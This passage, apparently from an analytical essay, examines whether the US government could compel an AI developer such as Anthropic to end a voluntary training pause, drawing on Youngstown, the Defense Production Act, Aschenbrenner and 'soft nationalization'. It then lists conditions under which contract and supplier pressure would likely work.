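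#### Can a president simply order a company to resume?

A president would need a law to force an end to a pause. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to stop a strike from interrupting production. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him this power. The steelworkers then struck for more than seven weeks.

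The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the government the power to end a pause, but nobody has tested whether it covers an order to train a new model.

### Published arguments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best-known reason to think pressure would be enough to end a pause. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work within a few years because of its military importance. He thought the government could do this without seizing the companies. They might join a national project more or less voluntarily, through defense contracts or a joint venture, much as they had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023.

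Events in 2026 support part of this. Eight companies agreed to work on classified networks, and six agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors after the White House meeting in September. No statute required these commitments. But in making them, the companies gave up little that they valued highly, and all of them kept the decision about when to train a model. Anthropic refused when the Pentagon asked for something the company did value highly, and it kept refusing after the government carried out its threats.

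Aschenbrenner's argument also leaves room for pauses. He wanted the United States to have a large lead over China partly so it could use some of that lead to work on safety. A government that followed his advice might tolerate a delay of a few months if it controlled the timing.

Other writers expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control through many smaller measures without owning the companies. These might include reporting rules, security requirements, limits on customers and board seats. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as "already moving along the soft-nationalization path" and points to the reporting rules in Biden's 2023 order. Each measure looks modest, so a company has no obvious moment to resist. After several years, it might have to consult officials before any major decision, including a decision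 to pause.

The export controls of June 2026 fit this account well. In about two weeks, the government obtained a promise of cooperation on how Anthropic released its models. But the export controls and the reporting rules supervised or restricted work that a company had chosen to do. Requiring a company to start a training run is very different from requiring it to report one. These measures show how a government could gain control over releases, and perhaps how it could impose a pause, but they are much weaker evidence that it could end one.

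jhallard provides the strongest case on the other side. In that essay's scenario, contract pressure gets the government an existing model, but a changed model comes only after a legal battle ends in compulsion. Even then, the government wins control of a company that is falling behind, because investors, customers and researchers have left. On this view, nothing short of compulsion would produce new training, and compulsion would ruin the thing the government wanted.

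So far, the financial part of that prediction looks wrong. Anthropic had a very public fight with the President and the Pentagon, and a few months later investors valued it at nearly a trillion dollars. Its suppliers also signed larger agreements with it. The government did less than in the scenario, though. It never forced Anthropic to retrain anything, and a court quickly blocked its broadest measures. Investors might react differently to an order that took control of the company's research.

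The claim about staff is harder to judge. Google's employees protested its classified agreement, the company signed anyway, and there is no public sign that its research suffered. But outsiders would have difficulty detecting a hidden slowdown. Those employees were also objecting to how the military might use a model they had already built. People might resist more if they had to build one they thought was dangerous.

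jhallard also raises the best objection to this argument. Developers are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, because any of them can leave or stop trying. A company in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research is much easier, since governments know how to put pressure on executives. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait suggests that models already do enough of this work for a delay to matter. If that trend continues, the difference between stopping work and starting it will shrink. Officials would need to persuade only the few people who decide whether to run the system.

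### When pressure would be likely to work

Pressure from contracts and suppliers would have the best chance of ending a pause under these conditions:

- The company is already close to resuming. A threat that costs it a few percent of revenue could bring the end of a pause forward by some weeks, but would do little in the first month after a frightening incident.
- It depends on the government for a substantial share of its income, either directly or through another part of the business.
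- Its suppliers would probably obey a boycott, and it does not expect a court to step in quickly. Private pressure on one cloud company would be more promising than a public order to all of them, because the paused company might never learn enough to sue.
- Officials make one clear demand and the company believes they will stop once it complies. Insults and announcements of a final decision work against this.
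- The company has begun to doubt that its pause is useful, usually because rivals are catching up or have moved ahead.
- Only a few people need to change their minds, and the company can resume without much enthusiasm from everyone else.

Several of these conditions could hold for a large developer near the end of a short pause while its rivals are still training, but very few would hold for an industry-wide pause after a serious accident.

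The government could also offer help. Anthropic said it delayed its next model to improve alignment and protect its weights. If federal security experts helped it secure those weights sooner, the company would have less reason to stay paused, and its researchers would have no reason to resent going back to work. This help lowers V without any threat. It would not persuade a company to resume if it had stopped because nobody knew how to make the next model safe.
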